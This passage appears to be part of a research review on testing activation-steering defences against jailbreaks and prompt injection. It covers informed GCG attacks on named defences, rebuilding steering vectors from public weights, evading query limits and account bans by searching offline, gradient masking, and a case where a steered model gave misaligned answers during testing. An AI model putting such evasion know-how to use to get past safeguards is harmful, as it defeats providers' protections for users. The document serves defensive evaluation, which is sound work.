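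According to Wei and colleagues, the measure that sets off the trigger is usually above 0.3 for images that jailbreak the model and below 0.1 for harmless ones. An attacker who keeps it under 0.2 therefore has to give up much of the movement that seems to cause the jailbreak, which plausibly explains why this rule is hard to avoid. The trigger may also do little for safety. When the team lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0, the attack success rate on HADES barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.4%, but accuracy on science questions fell from 64.0% to 59.3%. A defender worried about attacks on the trigger could almost remove it if they accepted that loss of accuracy.

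An attacker who knows the whole defence also knows which attacks it doesn't cover. JRS-Rem measures the effect of an image, so it does nothing when the prompt has no image, and Wei and colleagues list text-only jailbreaks as a limitation. Text-only attacks are outside JRS-Rem's stated scope, so they don't count as breaking it, but an attacker could use them to avoid it.

### The losses side by side

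The table below gives the strongest informed attack on each defence. The measures differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Measure | No defence | Uninformed attack | Strongest informed attack | Relative reduction, uninformed to informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering network, Mistral 7B v2 (Chen and colleagues) | Average StrongREJECT score, 0 to 100 | 63.34 | 7.10 | 15.54 | 89% to 75% |
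| Fixed refusal vector, Llama 3.1 8B (Sheng and colleagues) | Attack success rate | 42% and 42.5% | 0% | 20.5% | 100% to 52% |
| AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B (Sheng and colleagues) | Attack success rate | 42% and 42.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 93% to 89% |
| JRS-Rem, LLaVA 1.5 7B (Wei and colleagues) | Attack success rate | 79% | 12% | 14% | 85% to 82% |
| CounterSteer (Russinovich) | Episodes compromised | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | At most 2 of 52 | Not calculated |

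In the two rows from Sheng and colleagues, the first undefended rate is for the ordinary attack and the second is for the informed attack. The CounterSteer row combines two tests on different samples, so a relative reduction would mean little. The counts out of 8 come from suffixes that Russinovich made on the undefended model, and the count out of 52 comes from gradient attacks through the exact vector.

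In every row, the defence's developers also ran the attack. They know the defence better than anyone, which should help them attack it, but they have less reason than a rival to keep going after a search fails. The three steering papers on jailbreaks each tested informed attacks on only one model, although Chen's team used three models in total, Sheng's five and Wei's six. None of the three teams ran an informed attack on a competing published defence, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

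The fixed vector result is the most worrying in the table, because so many steering defences start from a fixed vector. The defence scored 100% against known attacks, but an informed search succeeded one time in five. CounterSteer is also a fixed vector and did much better, but its attacker controls only the tool output, not the whole request.

### Is the vector worth keeping secret?

A provider could publish how its defence works but keep the steering vector private. Whether this helps depends on how well an outsider can reconstruct the vector, and on how much an attacker gains from having the real one. Russinovich tested both for CounterSteer.

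The attacker who rebuilt the defence from its recipe got a vector about 14 degrees from the deployed one, a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. Attacks optimised using this copy compromised none of 12 episodes. The attacker who had the exact vector compromised at most 2 of 52 episodes.

The close match means the vector was never much of a secret. CounterSteer also doesn't seem to depend on secrecy, since giving the attacker the real vector helped them very little.

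The difference between 0 of 12 and 2 of 52 doesn't show that the exact vector is more useful to an attacker than the rebuilt copy. If attacks developed on the copy had a true success rate of 2 in 52, there would be about a 62% chance of seeing no successes in 12 episodes. The 12 episodes are also compatible with a true success rate above 20%, so the test rules out only a copy that lets the attacker break CounterSteer most of the time. If both searches were weak, we could infer little from the comparison about what a better attacker could do with the exact vector.

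Wei and colleagues provide separate evidence that outsiders can rebuild such vectors. They estimated the jailbreak direction ten times from random samples of 50 refused and 50 answered requests, and each estimate was very similar to the one from the full data set. When they replaced the direction from HADES with directions from two other collections of harmful requests, attack success rates on LLaVA 1.5 7B changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. An attacker who doesn't know which prompts the defender used could therefore use a different public collection and still get a direction that works about as well.

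A steering vector makes a poor key because a provider can't easily replace it after a leak. A new vector fitted from new prompts would point in nearly the same direction as the old one. This similarity is a good sign for the method, because it suggests that the vector reflects something real about the model and not an accident of the data, but it also means that the provider has no substantially different key to choose.

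The strength may be easier to keep secret, since a provider can set it to any number. Sheng and colleagues found that small changes in strength can greatly affect how many attacks are blocked. They tested AlphaSteer on FlipAttack, which disguises requests by reversing the order of characters or words. It blocked 2% of the prompts in one version of the attack at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the default for Llama 3.1. For another version, the figures were 0%, 18% and 84%.

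An attacker who knows the strength therefore knows how far a prompt has to go to get past the rule, and on this evidence the margin can be narrow. A provider has limited room to hide the strength, because a much lower value removes the protection and a much higher one may make the model refuse harmless requests. Picking a new strength at random for each request would stop an attacker from learning the next value from the last one, but going by AlphaSteer's results, every draw much below 0.5 would let many of the flipped prompts through, and an attacker could send the same prompt until a low one came up.

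Keeping a defence's design secret may protect it more than keeping its steering vector secret. An attacker who learned how MELON worked did noticeably better than one who didn't, whereas an attacker who already knows that a model uses CounterSteer seems to gain little from learning the vector's exact values. But papers describe their designs in full and often publish the code, so the design is usually already public.

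### Outside attempts

No outside team appears to have published an informed attack on any of the four defences. The closest test is by Chen's team, who ran AlphaSteer as a baseline. It cut the GCG score from 29.79 to 6.62 on Llama 3 8B and from 49.94 to 5.21 on Qwen2.5 7B. These results come from a competing team with no reason to favour AlphaSteer, and they support the claim that it works against known attacks. But the suffixes weren't made to beat AlphaSteer, so the results can't confirm the 95.5% that Sheng and colleagues report against an informed attacker.

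Work on related defences gives some reason for caution. Researchers found in 2024 that attackers can evade monitors that read a model's activations. In 2026, researchers reported that attackers had broken AdaSteer by editing activations. Those attackers had more power than any in the table above, since they could change the model's internal state as well as its input.

Wei and colleagues measured how much that extra power helps an attacker. They took harmful requests that LLaVA 1.5 7B had refused and moved the activations along the jailbreak direction. This turned 67.7% to 80.1% of the refusals into harmful answers, depending on the size of the change. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction did so for at most 1.6%. Someone who can write to the activations can therefore also use the vector from the defence as an effective attack, which the team acknowledges as a risk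 of publishing it.

Rebuilding these defences for an outside test would be easy. Sheng et al. and Wei et al. have both released their code. AlphaSteer takes about 90 seconds to fit on Llama 3.1 8B, and JRS-Rem needs only 100 example requests. Nearly all of the work would be in searching for attacks, and a team that wanted to check the 95.5% could start by running the search for more than 200 steps on the same model.

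## When does a failed white-box attack count as evidence of robustness?

A white-box attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that the defence is robust. A failure is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack was more likely to beat a weak defence. Suppose a reader initially thinks that a steering defence is as likely to be weak as strong, and that a strong one would survive any attack. If the attack would beat a weak defence nine times in ten, its failure lowers the chance that the defence is weak from 50% to 9%. If it would beat a weak defence only two times in ten, the chance falls only to 44%.

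A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack beats it, however many others it withstood. The low attack success rates that steering papers report are therefore the ones that need checking.

### How long the search ran

Sheng and colleagues ran their informed GCG attack on AlphaSteer for 200 steps. Their appendix doesn't state the number of candidate suffixes per step or the number of restarts. If they used 512 candidates per step, the number Nasr and colleagues give for a standard 500-step run, the search would have tried 102,400 suffixes per request, or 40% of the standard 256,000.

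A short search isn't necessarily an unfinished one, and the loss helps to tell them apart. In GCG the loss is

loss = −log p(target phrase, given the prompt and suffix)

where the target phrase is the compliant opening that GCG aims for. The search tries to make the loss as small as possible. After 200 steps it was 1.28 on the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, 1.55 with the fixed refusal vector and 1.78 with AlphaSteer. By this formula, the target phrase had a probability of 28%, 21% and 17% respectively. (Many implementations average the loss over the tokens of the phrase, which would make the whole phrase less likely than that.)

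Sheng and colleagues treat the slower convergence and higher final loss as signs of robustness, but slow convergence can also mean that the search stopped too early. A steered model starts out more likely to refuse, so the search begins further from its goal and may need more than 200 steps to reach it. If the loss was still falling at step 200, a longer run could well have found more successful suffixes, but it would probably have added little if the loss had been flat for the last hundred steps.

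The loss is also a poor measure of attack success because it reflects only how likely the opening phrase is. The phrase was about 40% less likely with AlphaSteer than with the undefended model, while the attack success rate was nearly 90% lower.

Restarting a search makes an attack less likely to fail because of an unlucky starting point. GCG changes a suffix one token at a time, so it can reach a point where no single change helps, and a new search from a different suffix may avoid that point. If one search per request beats AlphaSteer 4.5% of the time, ten independent searches per request would beat it on between 4.5% and 37% of requests. The rate would be 4.5% if the searches succeeded on the same requests every time, and 37% if every request were equally vulnerable, since 1 − (1 − 0.045)^10 is 37%.

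Real searches seem to fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, repeated the same search on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, without any defence. It succeeded on 74% of requests, and the correlation between the successes of two runs was 0.62, where 1 would mean that both runs beat exactly the same requests. The chance that both runs succeed on a request is then

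0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

so at least one of the two would succeed on about 81%. A paper that ran the search once would have reported 74%.

Russinovich's attack through CounterSteer's exact vector allowed 500 steps per search and stopped early once the loss converged, which happened in 49 of 52 searches. The other three ran out of steps without succeeding. The high rate of convergence makes it less likely that the searches were too short, but he ran only one per episode, so the effect of restarts is unknown.

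### An attack has to work on something

The simplest control is to run the attack where it ought to succeed. Sheng and colleagues ran the same GCG search on the undefended model, where it succeeded 42.5% of the time. Llama 3.1 already refuses most plain harmful requests, so GCG clearly had an effect. But it failed on more than half of the requests even without a defence, and its failures on those requests are no evidence that AlphaSteer is robust.

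As a control in CounterSteer, Russinovich took the suffixes he had optimised through the defended model and replayed them on the undefended one. They succeeded in 22 of 52 episodes, while plain injection, the same planted text with no optimised suffix, succeeded in 26. Because the optimised text did no better than the text the search started from, he does not treat the replay as evidence that the attack was strong.

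The results with the defence switched on are similar. The optimised suffixes compromised two episodes, and plain injection compromised one other episode where the suffix failed. So an attacker with complete knowledge of the vector succeeded one more time than an attacker who did no search, and one who tried both texts would have compromised three episodes.

The control is imperfect because a suffix made to beat the defended model won't necessarily work on the undefended one. One of the two successful suffixes worked only with CounterSteer on. A separate search on the undefended model with the same budget would have been a fairer test of the attack.

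The attack through a rebuilt copy of CounterSteer has a similar problem. It failed on all 12 episodes against the real defence, but it also failed on all 12 against the attacker's copy, which supplied the gradients. These failures therefore can't show how well the copy approximates the original.

Russinovich also attacked CounterSteer on Qwen3-30B and calls that run inconclusive, although no attack succeeded. It used 16 samples with three searches of 250 steps on each, and the loss was still falling at the end of 31 of the 48 searches. Without the defence, plain injection already succeeded on 10 of the 16 samples, and GCG added only one more. The model did not write GCG's target text in any of those successes.

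### Searching for the wrong thing

That last detail about Qwen3-30B suggests that an attack can also fail because it has the wrong target. GCG pushes the model toward a particular output, and the search is wasted if successful attacks don't normally produce that output.

When Russinovich tested CounterSteer against parameter manipulation, his white-box attack did much worse than a simple query search. The white-box attack used the exact vector and 500 optimisation steps, but its optimised text compromised only 1 of 52 episodes. Plain injection compromised the same episode with identical output. The query search tried just 24 wordings and broke 13 of 18 samples. The samples differ, but that alone can't explain such a large gap, so the white-box result on its own would overstate CounterSteer's robustness.

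The gradient search had been optimising for an immediate tool call, but in all 306 successful parameter attacks he examined, the model reasoned before making the call. So he changed the search to place the call after the model's own reasoning. It still found no success that he could credit to the gradients, but 51 of the 52 searches stalled, with a median final loss of 2.7. He doesn't claim robustness from either run.

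Gradient attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient flat, noisy or misleading without removing the inputs that would defeat it. Triggered steering rules and the steering network of Chen and colleagues are obvious candidates for masking, because their gradients contain little information about how the edit would change with the prompt. The best check is an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as a long search in which a language model or people repeatedly query the defended model. If that attack does much better than the white-box one, the white-box result was misleading.

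A failed attack is more informative when the researcher knows how close it came to succeeding. CounterSteer's edit has a fixed size, so it has less effect on a longer activation. Russinovich found that lengthening the activations by a factor of 1.25 raised the success rate of one type of parameter attack from 9.6% to 59.6%, though a smaller factor might also have been enough. He then tried 14 ways of writing text that might lengthen them, and the most effective one did so by a factor of 1.006.

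Here the gap between what the attacker needed and what they achieved is better evidence of robustness than a low success rate alone. It doesn't cover every attack on the rule, though, because he hasn't tested text optimised to lie less along the steering direction. That attack resembles the one that did the most damage to Chen's network.

### What small counts allow

Two successes in 52 episodes is a rate of 3.8%, but chance could easily have produced that count from a higher or lower true rate. Russinovich gives 95% Wilson intervals. For k successes in n episodes, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

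[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 successes in 52, the interval is centred on 0.070 with a half-width of 0.060, so it runs from about 1% to 13%. With no successes, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which for 12 episodes is 3.84/15.84, or 24%.

| Successes | Test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | CounterSteer, rebuilt vector | 0% to 24% |
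| 0 of 16 | CounterSteer, earlier exact-vector run of 250 steps | 0% to 19% |
| 2 of 52 | CounterSteer, exact vector, 500 steps | 1% to 13% |
| 0 of 73 | Hypothetical | 0% to 5% |
| 0 of 381 | Hypothetical | 0% to 1% |

A team needs at least 73 episodes with no successes to rule out a true attack success rate above 5%, and about 380 to rule out a rate above 1%. Few teams run that many white-box searches, because each one takes a lot of compute.

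The interval estimates how the same attack would perform over many more episodes of the same kind. It doesn't account for better attacks, so 13% isn't an upper limit on what an attacker with the exact vector could achieve.

Treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness also assumes that the episodes are a fair sample. Russinovich planned 16 episodes for the rebuilt-vector test, but two of the eight batches never finished, and the four missing episodes weren't a random selection. He also found that separate runs on the same hardware could differ even when the model always picked its most probable next token. On 52 parameter-manipulation episodes, this changed the count by one or two successes, as many as the exact-vector test recorded in total.

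### JBShield's zero

JBShield detects jailbreaks by checking a model's activations for two concepts, toxic content and jailbreaking, and flags a prompt when both score above their thresholds. Its developers modified GCG attacks to target the detector, ran them on Llama 3 8B, and reported a 0% success rate. This was a good test by the standards of steering papers, because it was adaptive and the team ran it before publication.

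*Revisiting JBShield* then attacked the detector again, using 600 steps of GCG and an attacker who knows the detector's settings. Over five configurations on Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at most. It also succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against JBShield's second component, which tries to make the model's replies safe. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples didn't remove the weakness.

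The Worcester researchers didn't succeed at first. Simple variations on GCG failed to beat the detector consistently, so they worked through three versions of their attack, designing each new one to address the shortcomings of the last. A team that stopped after the first version could have reported a low success rate in good faith.

Circuit breakers have a similar history. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Schwinn and Geisler beat both released circuit-breaker models 100% of the time after making only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. The attack edits the numbers that represent the input tokens, which requires more access than typing a prompt, but the original evaluators had given the attacker the same access and still found the models hard to break.

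The Worcester researchers propose a replacement detector called RTV. It measures how closely the activations line up with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, and flags prompts with an unusual profile. They expect it to be harder to evade because an attacker must suppress refusal while keeping the profile of a harmless prompt. When they attacked it with full knowledge of its design, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much compute.

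The 7% figure is easier to interpret than JBShield's 0% because it is reported with a trade-off and comes from people who had just broken a similar detector. But like JBShield's 0%, it comes from the first adaptive test of a defence, run by the people who proposed it. It should carry more weight after another team has tried to break the defence.

Another team can continue a failed attack only if the first team releases enough of its work. Russinovich has published his attack programs, the fitted vectors and the output for every sample, so a sceptic could continue his unfinished searches on Qwen3-30B. If he had published only a success rate, the sceptic would have to start again, and a different result might only mean that the two attacks were different.

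### The same attacker for every defence

When a team attacks only its own defence, a reader cannot tell whether the attack is any good in general. Running it on several defences helps, as long as the team adapts it to each one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards this way on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, running each attack three times. None of the safeguards is a steering rule, but two are probes that read activations. Where a safeguard has a threshold, they set it to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, so that it couldn't look good by blocking everything. Their attacker knows which safeguard it faces. They say they couldn't make the attack on one safeguard adaptive within their budget, which matters when interpreting that safeguard's result.

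Vicuna was the main model because its own safety training is weak. Llama 2 refuses more, and even without a safeguard the attack succeeded on it so rarely that there was little to measure.

The main attack was a genetic search, which repeatedly recombines and edits a population of prompts. It succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time against a guard model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checks prompts and replies. A safeguard that scrambles characters in several copies of the prompt lowered the rate to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. One of those five, a probe on a middle layer, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well (AUROC 0.93) but blocked none of the attack prompts.

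A low attack success rate can overstate robustness even when the test has an informed attacker, repeated runs and an undefended control. Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack on the guard model met those conditions and succeeded 3% of the time. Their second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with one thirtieth of the search budget. A bigger budget therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, and a paper that reports only one kind of search doesn't show how well another kind would do.

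*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues later tested with published jailbreaks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and gradients and the detector itself. Before testing MTK, they built a separate version of GCG for each of four rival detectors. One of these, HiddenDetect, compares activations with a refusal vector at selected layers. Under attack, its detection rate dropped to almost zero, and 78% of attacks on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

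MTK still detected 85% of the prompts in an adaptive attack on Vicuna. The collapse of HiddenDetect shows that the team could build an effective attack, which most steering papers don't establish. But each detector needs a different attack, so the one on MTK may not have been as good. MTK describes a prompt by ranking its nearest harmless neighbours at each layer, and ranks change in jumps. Zhang and colleagues consider the method hard to optimise against directly and present this as an advantage. Gradient masking is also most likely in this situation, so an attack that works without gradients would be a better test.

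There is some evidence that the 85% doesn't carry over to other attacks and models. MTK missed nearly all the SAA prompts on Llama 3 8B, even though nobody had adapted those prompts to MTK.

### What a paper should report

For readers to interpret a low success rate under white-box attack, a paper should give:

- what the attacker had, including the deployed vector, strength and any threshold, and what the researchers withheld
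- the number of steps, candidates per step, restarts and requests, and the rule for stopping a search
- the loss curves, and how many searches were still improving when they ended
- the success rate of a search with the same budget on the undefended model, and of the plain request or injection on both models
- the result of at least one attack through the defence that doesn't use gradients
- raw counts with confidence intervals, including attempts that never finished
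- the attack code and the model's replies, so that somebody else can continue the search

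## Which assumptions fit hosted models, and which fit open weights?

The attacker to assume when testing a steering defence depends on who runs the model and whether its weights are public. If a company keeps the weights private, users can only send prompts, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without the steering. The same defence can therefore be useful in one setting and worthless in the other, so a single attack success rate can't cover both.

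Most cases fit one of four deployments: a closed model behind an interface, a hosted service that steers a model anyone can download, open weights that the attacker runs, and open weights that an honest operator uses in an assistant that reads hostile text.

### A closed model behind an interface

With a closed model, the attacker sees the replies and sometimes the probabilities of the next tokens. They can change only the prompt, and each attempt uses up messages, money and accounts. They can't read the model's activations, so they can't compute its refusal direction or copy the defence. They may still know how the defence works from a paper or a leak.

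*Steering Externalities* gives its attacker only this much access, and measures how far a developer's own steering for usefulness makes the attacks easier.

The team built a compliance vector and a JSON vector for each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The compliance vector came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing answer, and cut refusals of harmless requests on Gemma from 18% to 1%. The JSON vector came from 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON, and raised the share of valid JSON on Llama 2 from 61% to 74%.

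The team then sent the steered models harmful requests from HarmBench, both as written and through three automated attacks that revise their prompts after each reply. These are the attack success rates on Llama 2:

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Requests | No steering | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

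CoP, which combines several persuasion techniques, already worked on most requests without steering. With compliance steering, its failure rate dropped from 23% to 5%. The differences for PAIR and TAP are between two and seven requests, so chance could explain some of them.

Plain harmful requests also succeeded more often. On Llama 3, compliance steering raised their success rate from 2% to 38.5% according to the main text, or from 4% to 36% according to an appendix. JSON steering, which is unrelated to safety, raised the rate on Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%. The size of the effect depends on the judge. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, compliance steering lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one automated judge, and from 86% to 30% according to another.

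A provider should therefore test a steering defence with all its other steering switched on, because a vector for helpfulness may partly cancel a vector for safety. The team also tried combining both aims in one vector, built from 50 harmless prompts paired with willing answers and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. With this vector on Llama 3, plain requests succeeded 5% of the time and CoP 76%, close to the 4% and 73% without steering. The combined vector avoided most of the damage but didn't make the model safer than the unsteered version.

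The tests assume an attacker who can only send queries, which is realistic when a company keeps its weights private. But anyone can download the three models tested, and the methods for computing the steering vectors are published. If a company offered one of these steered models as a service, attackers could do much more than send queries.

### A hosted service that steers a public model

A company might download an open model, add a steering defence and sell access to the result. Its users see only replies, but they can download the same weights. If the company names the model and uses a published method, an attacker can rebuild the defence locally, search for prompts that beat the copy, and send only those prompts to the service. The search can run for weeks without the company seeing it.

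The finished prompts will work only if the copy is close enough to the hosted model. The vector is probably the easiest part to copy, since Russinovich got a nearly identical one by rerunning his own recipe, though he reused the original fitting samples. Vectors from a wider draw of samples were about 24 to 28 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.88 to 0.91), and he hasn't tested whether attacks transfer across that gap. The service may also use a different steering strength, a system prompt the attacker can't see, or weights stored at a different precision.

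These differences protect the service less than they seem to, because an attacker can prepare many prompts. If each prompt that beat the copy had an independent one-in-five chance of also beating the service, ten such prompts would give the attacker an 89% chance of at least one success.

The company could make copying harder by training the weights further and keeping the result private. The attacker would then have to search for attacks using a related model, which is closer to attacking a closed model.

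### Safeguards around a hosted model

A provider can limit queries, ban accounts, keep logs and add filters. These measures are separate from the steering defence, but they affect what an attacker can achieve against the service.

Query limits slow attackers who must learn from the service's replies. At 50 messages a day, one account would need 16 days to send the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed each search. A hundred accounts would need to send only eight each, so the limit's effect depends on how well the provider controls who can open an account. Query limits hardly affect an attacker who has rebuilt the defence, because they can run the search on their own copy.

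Account bans have the same weakness. A query attacker usually collects many refusals before succeeding, and a run of refused harmful requests from one account is easy to notice. An attacker who rebuilds the defence can make the failed attempts on their own copy, so the first message the provider sees may be one that works. Bans do even less against prompt injection, because the planted text reaches the model through the victim's account and the attacker needs none.

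After an attack, a provider that keeps logs can look for other accounts that used the same prompt, and add the prompt to a filter or to the data for refitting the steering rule. A developer who releases open weights can't do this for copies that other people run. But the provider has to notice the attack first, and a successful jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation.

An extra filter helps only if it catches prompts that steering misses. If steering and the filter each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same prompts. Attackers will look for prompts that get past both, so the 1% figure is optimistic.

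A provider testing a steering defence should therefore measure it both alone and as part of the full service. The full-service result is closer to what users and attackers experience, but the provider may later change a filter or raise a query limit. The result for steering alone shows how much protection would remain without those other measures.

Google DeepMind uses probes that read activations to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed this deployment. They tested probes on offensive hacking requests, including conversations with several turns, very long prompts and adaptive attacks. The probes failed to generalise when real use differed from the training data in important ways. Pairing them with a language model prompted to judge the conversation gave the best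 accuracy while using little compute.

These probes don't change the model's activations, so their results can't show whether steering would work in Gemini. The same kinds of tests are still relevant to steering. Papers that use steering against jailbreaks mostly test single prompts, but a provider would need to know whether the defence still works late in a long conversation.

### What an attacker can carry to someone else's machine

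An attacker with a model's weights can use them to find an adversarial prompt, which may work wherever the same model accepts text input. They can also change activations directly, but only on a machine they control. Researchers call both white-box attacks, though only the prompt can be used against a hosted model.

Developers can edit the activations of their own closed models. According to Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Anthropic found almost no unsafe responses in standard tests of Claude 4.5, but more when it steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested. In one trial, 8% of responses were misaligned. Claude users, who can't edit the model's activations, couldn't have run that experiment. Anthropic used steering as a test, and Google DeepMind's probes only read activations, so neither is a steering defence in production.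 However, a company could run one without announcing it.

Mishra and colleagues asked whether any prompt could produce the same activations as steering. They prove that for any two different prompts s and s′, and any token position in each,

P(r̃(s) = r(s′)) = 0

where r̃(s) is the activation that s produces with steering, r(s′) is the activation that s′ produces without it, and the probability is over the model's random starting weights. The steering vector is a difference of average activations, like the refusal direction, computed from at least two prompts on each side.

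The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, so it is enough to find one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero. The team constructs one for each possible case. Because only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, the chance that any of them gives an exact match is also zero.

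Two related theorems cover other vectors. A random vector almost surely gives no match. If a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

The results rely on the assumptions that the functions inside the layers are smooth, the starting weights are random, the amount of training is finite, and the prompts used to compute the vector differ in length and wording. Real models usually satisfy these conditions, but the proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. The team didn't prove the result for heavily rounded (quantised) models, though a test on one gave similar results.

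The theorem concerns only exact equality. It holds even for steering so weak that the model's reply never changes, so the lack of an exact match doesn't show that no prompt can produce the steered behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave for later work how close a prompt can get.

The theorem also doesn't show that a steering defence is hard to beat, because an attacker only needs a prompt that gets a harmful answer while the defence's vector is applied. The prompt doesn't have to cancel the vector exactly.

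The experiments used three small models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters each. The team steered the models away from refusal on ten harmful prompts and towards an "evil" persona on ten others. They then ran SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every possible token at each position in turn. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The tokens with the closest activations usually spelled out the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as normal.

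SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so the team also tried longer ones, placing up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, as it does when steered, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

The last experiment compared steering to a simple attack that makes the model's reply begin with a set word. The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that models didn't refuse, with refusals identified by matching phrases.

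| Model | No attack | Reply begins with a set word | Steering away from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed. A model trained this way refused everything when the attacker could only choose the first word, and almost nothing when the attacker could steer it. A successful steering attack is therefore poor evidence that a hosted model is vulnerable to prompts. But phrase matching can overstate harm, and resisting one simple attack doesn't show that the model would withstand others.

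### Suffixes that imitate steering

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, reports that text can often reproduce the effect of steering. Akar adds a steering vector at a few tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, and records the resulting activations at four layers. A modified version of GCG then searches for a 20-token suffix that minimises the sum of squared distances between the unsteered model's activations and the recorded ones, so an exact match isn't needed.

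Finding the suffix requires the model's weights, but the finished suffix is ordinary text. In tests with a steering vector that makes models answer in German, between 86.7% and 100% of the suffixes produced German replies to 30 English prompts on four models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, the suffixes succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the steering vector itself.

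The method worked less well for refusal. These are the results for 22 harmful requests to Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Harmful reply, by the HarmBench judge | No refusal phrase in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector applied directly | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Suffix that imitates the vector | 27.3% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary GCG suffix | 13.6% | 36.4% |

The suffixes nearly always stopped the model from using refusal phrases, but only 6 of the 22 replies were harmful, compared with 11 for direct steering. On Qwen3 1.7B, the imitating suffixes got harmful replies to 9 of the 22 requests, compared with 11 for ordinary GCG. Doubling the search to 500 steps raised the totals for imitating suffixes to 7 on Gemma and 12 on Qwen3, so the shorter searches had stopped too early to show the method's full success rate. With only 22 requests, small differences between the methods mean little.

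The two papers don't contradict each other about exact matches, because Akar never claims one. They also steer different tokens. Mishra and colleagues add the vector at every position, including the request itself, but a suffix can't affect the activations of the text before it because the model processes text from left to right. Akar's suffixes only have to match the few tokens that come after them. At the same steering strength, when Akar placed the optimised text before the prompt instead, matching only those few tokens gave German replies 60% of the time, and matching the prompt's tokens as well gave them 33.3% of the time.

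Mishra and colleagues warn against taking successful steering as a sign that a prompt could do the same, whereas Akar concludes that input text can reproduce a steering vector's behaviour with some loss. The refusal results support a middle position. An attacker can use steering to find a model state to aim for, and a search for text sometimes gets close enough to it, but the search's success rate has to be measured separately. Akar tested models without a steering defence, so the thesis doesn't show how well suffixes that imitate steering would work against one.

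The thesis also gives some evidence about attacks on closed models. Akar trained a single suffix on 22 harmful requests to Gemma 2 2B, and it got harmful replies to 31.8% of new requests to that model. It got none from the larger Gemma 2 9B, even to the training requests. A suffix trained on Qwen3 1.7B succeeded on 59.1% of new requests to that model, but on 9.1% of the training requests when used on Qwen3 4B. An attacker who searches on a small relative of a closed model may therefore have little success. If a service steers a public model, the attacker can search on that same model, so the suffix doesn't have to transfer.

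### Open weights that the attacker runs

An attacker who runs the model also runs the code that applies the steering, and can delete it. The relevant success rate is then the undefended model's. The attacker can also steer the model away from refusal, as in the last column of the phrase-matching table, or make the same change permanently in the weights.

A developer could hide a fixed vector in the released weights by adding it as a constant inside one layer. This might stop a casual user, but someone who knew about the constant could remove it, just as they could remove refusal. An attacker has to undo safety training that changes the weights, such as circuit breakers, but can simply leave out a separate steering rule.

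The success rate of prompts against the defended model therefore doesn't measure the risk of releasing the weights. A developer should ask what harm the model could help with once someone has removed its safeguards. Mishra and colleagues cite a study that estimated this by fine-tuning open models for misuse in high-risk fields and comparing them with frontier models. In a test like that, the steering defence would be off from the start.

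A company that releases a model's weights and also sells access to a steered version needs separate tests for the two, because a good result for the hosted version does not make the released weights safer.

### Open weights that an honest operator runs

An attacker may have a model's weights without controlling the copy they are attacking. For example, an office might run a downloaded model as an assistant that reads email, with a steering defence against prompt injection. The attacker can study the weights and may have the exact steering vector, but the office runs the steering and the attacker can only send an email. Russinovich points out that having a model's weights gives no access to the assistant's tools, passwords or servers.

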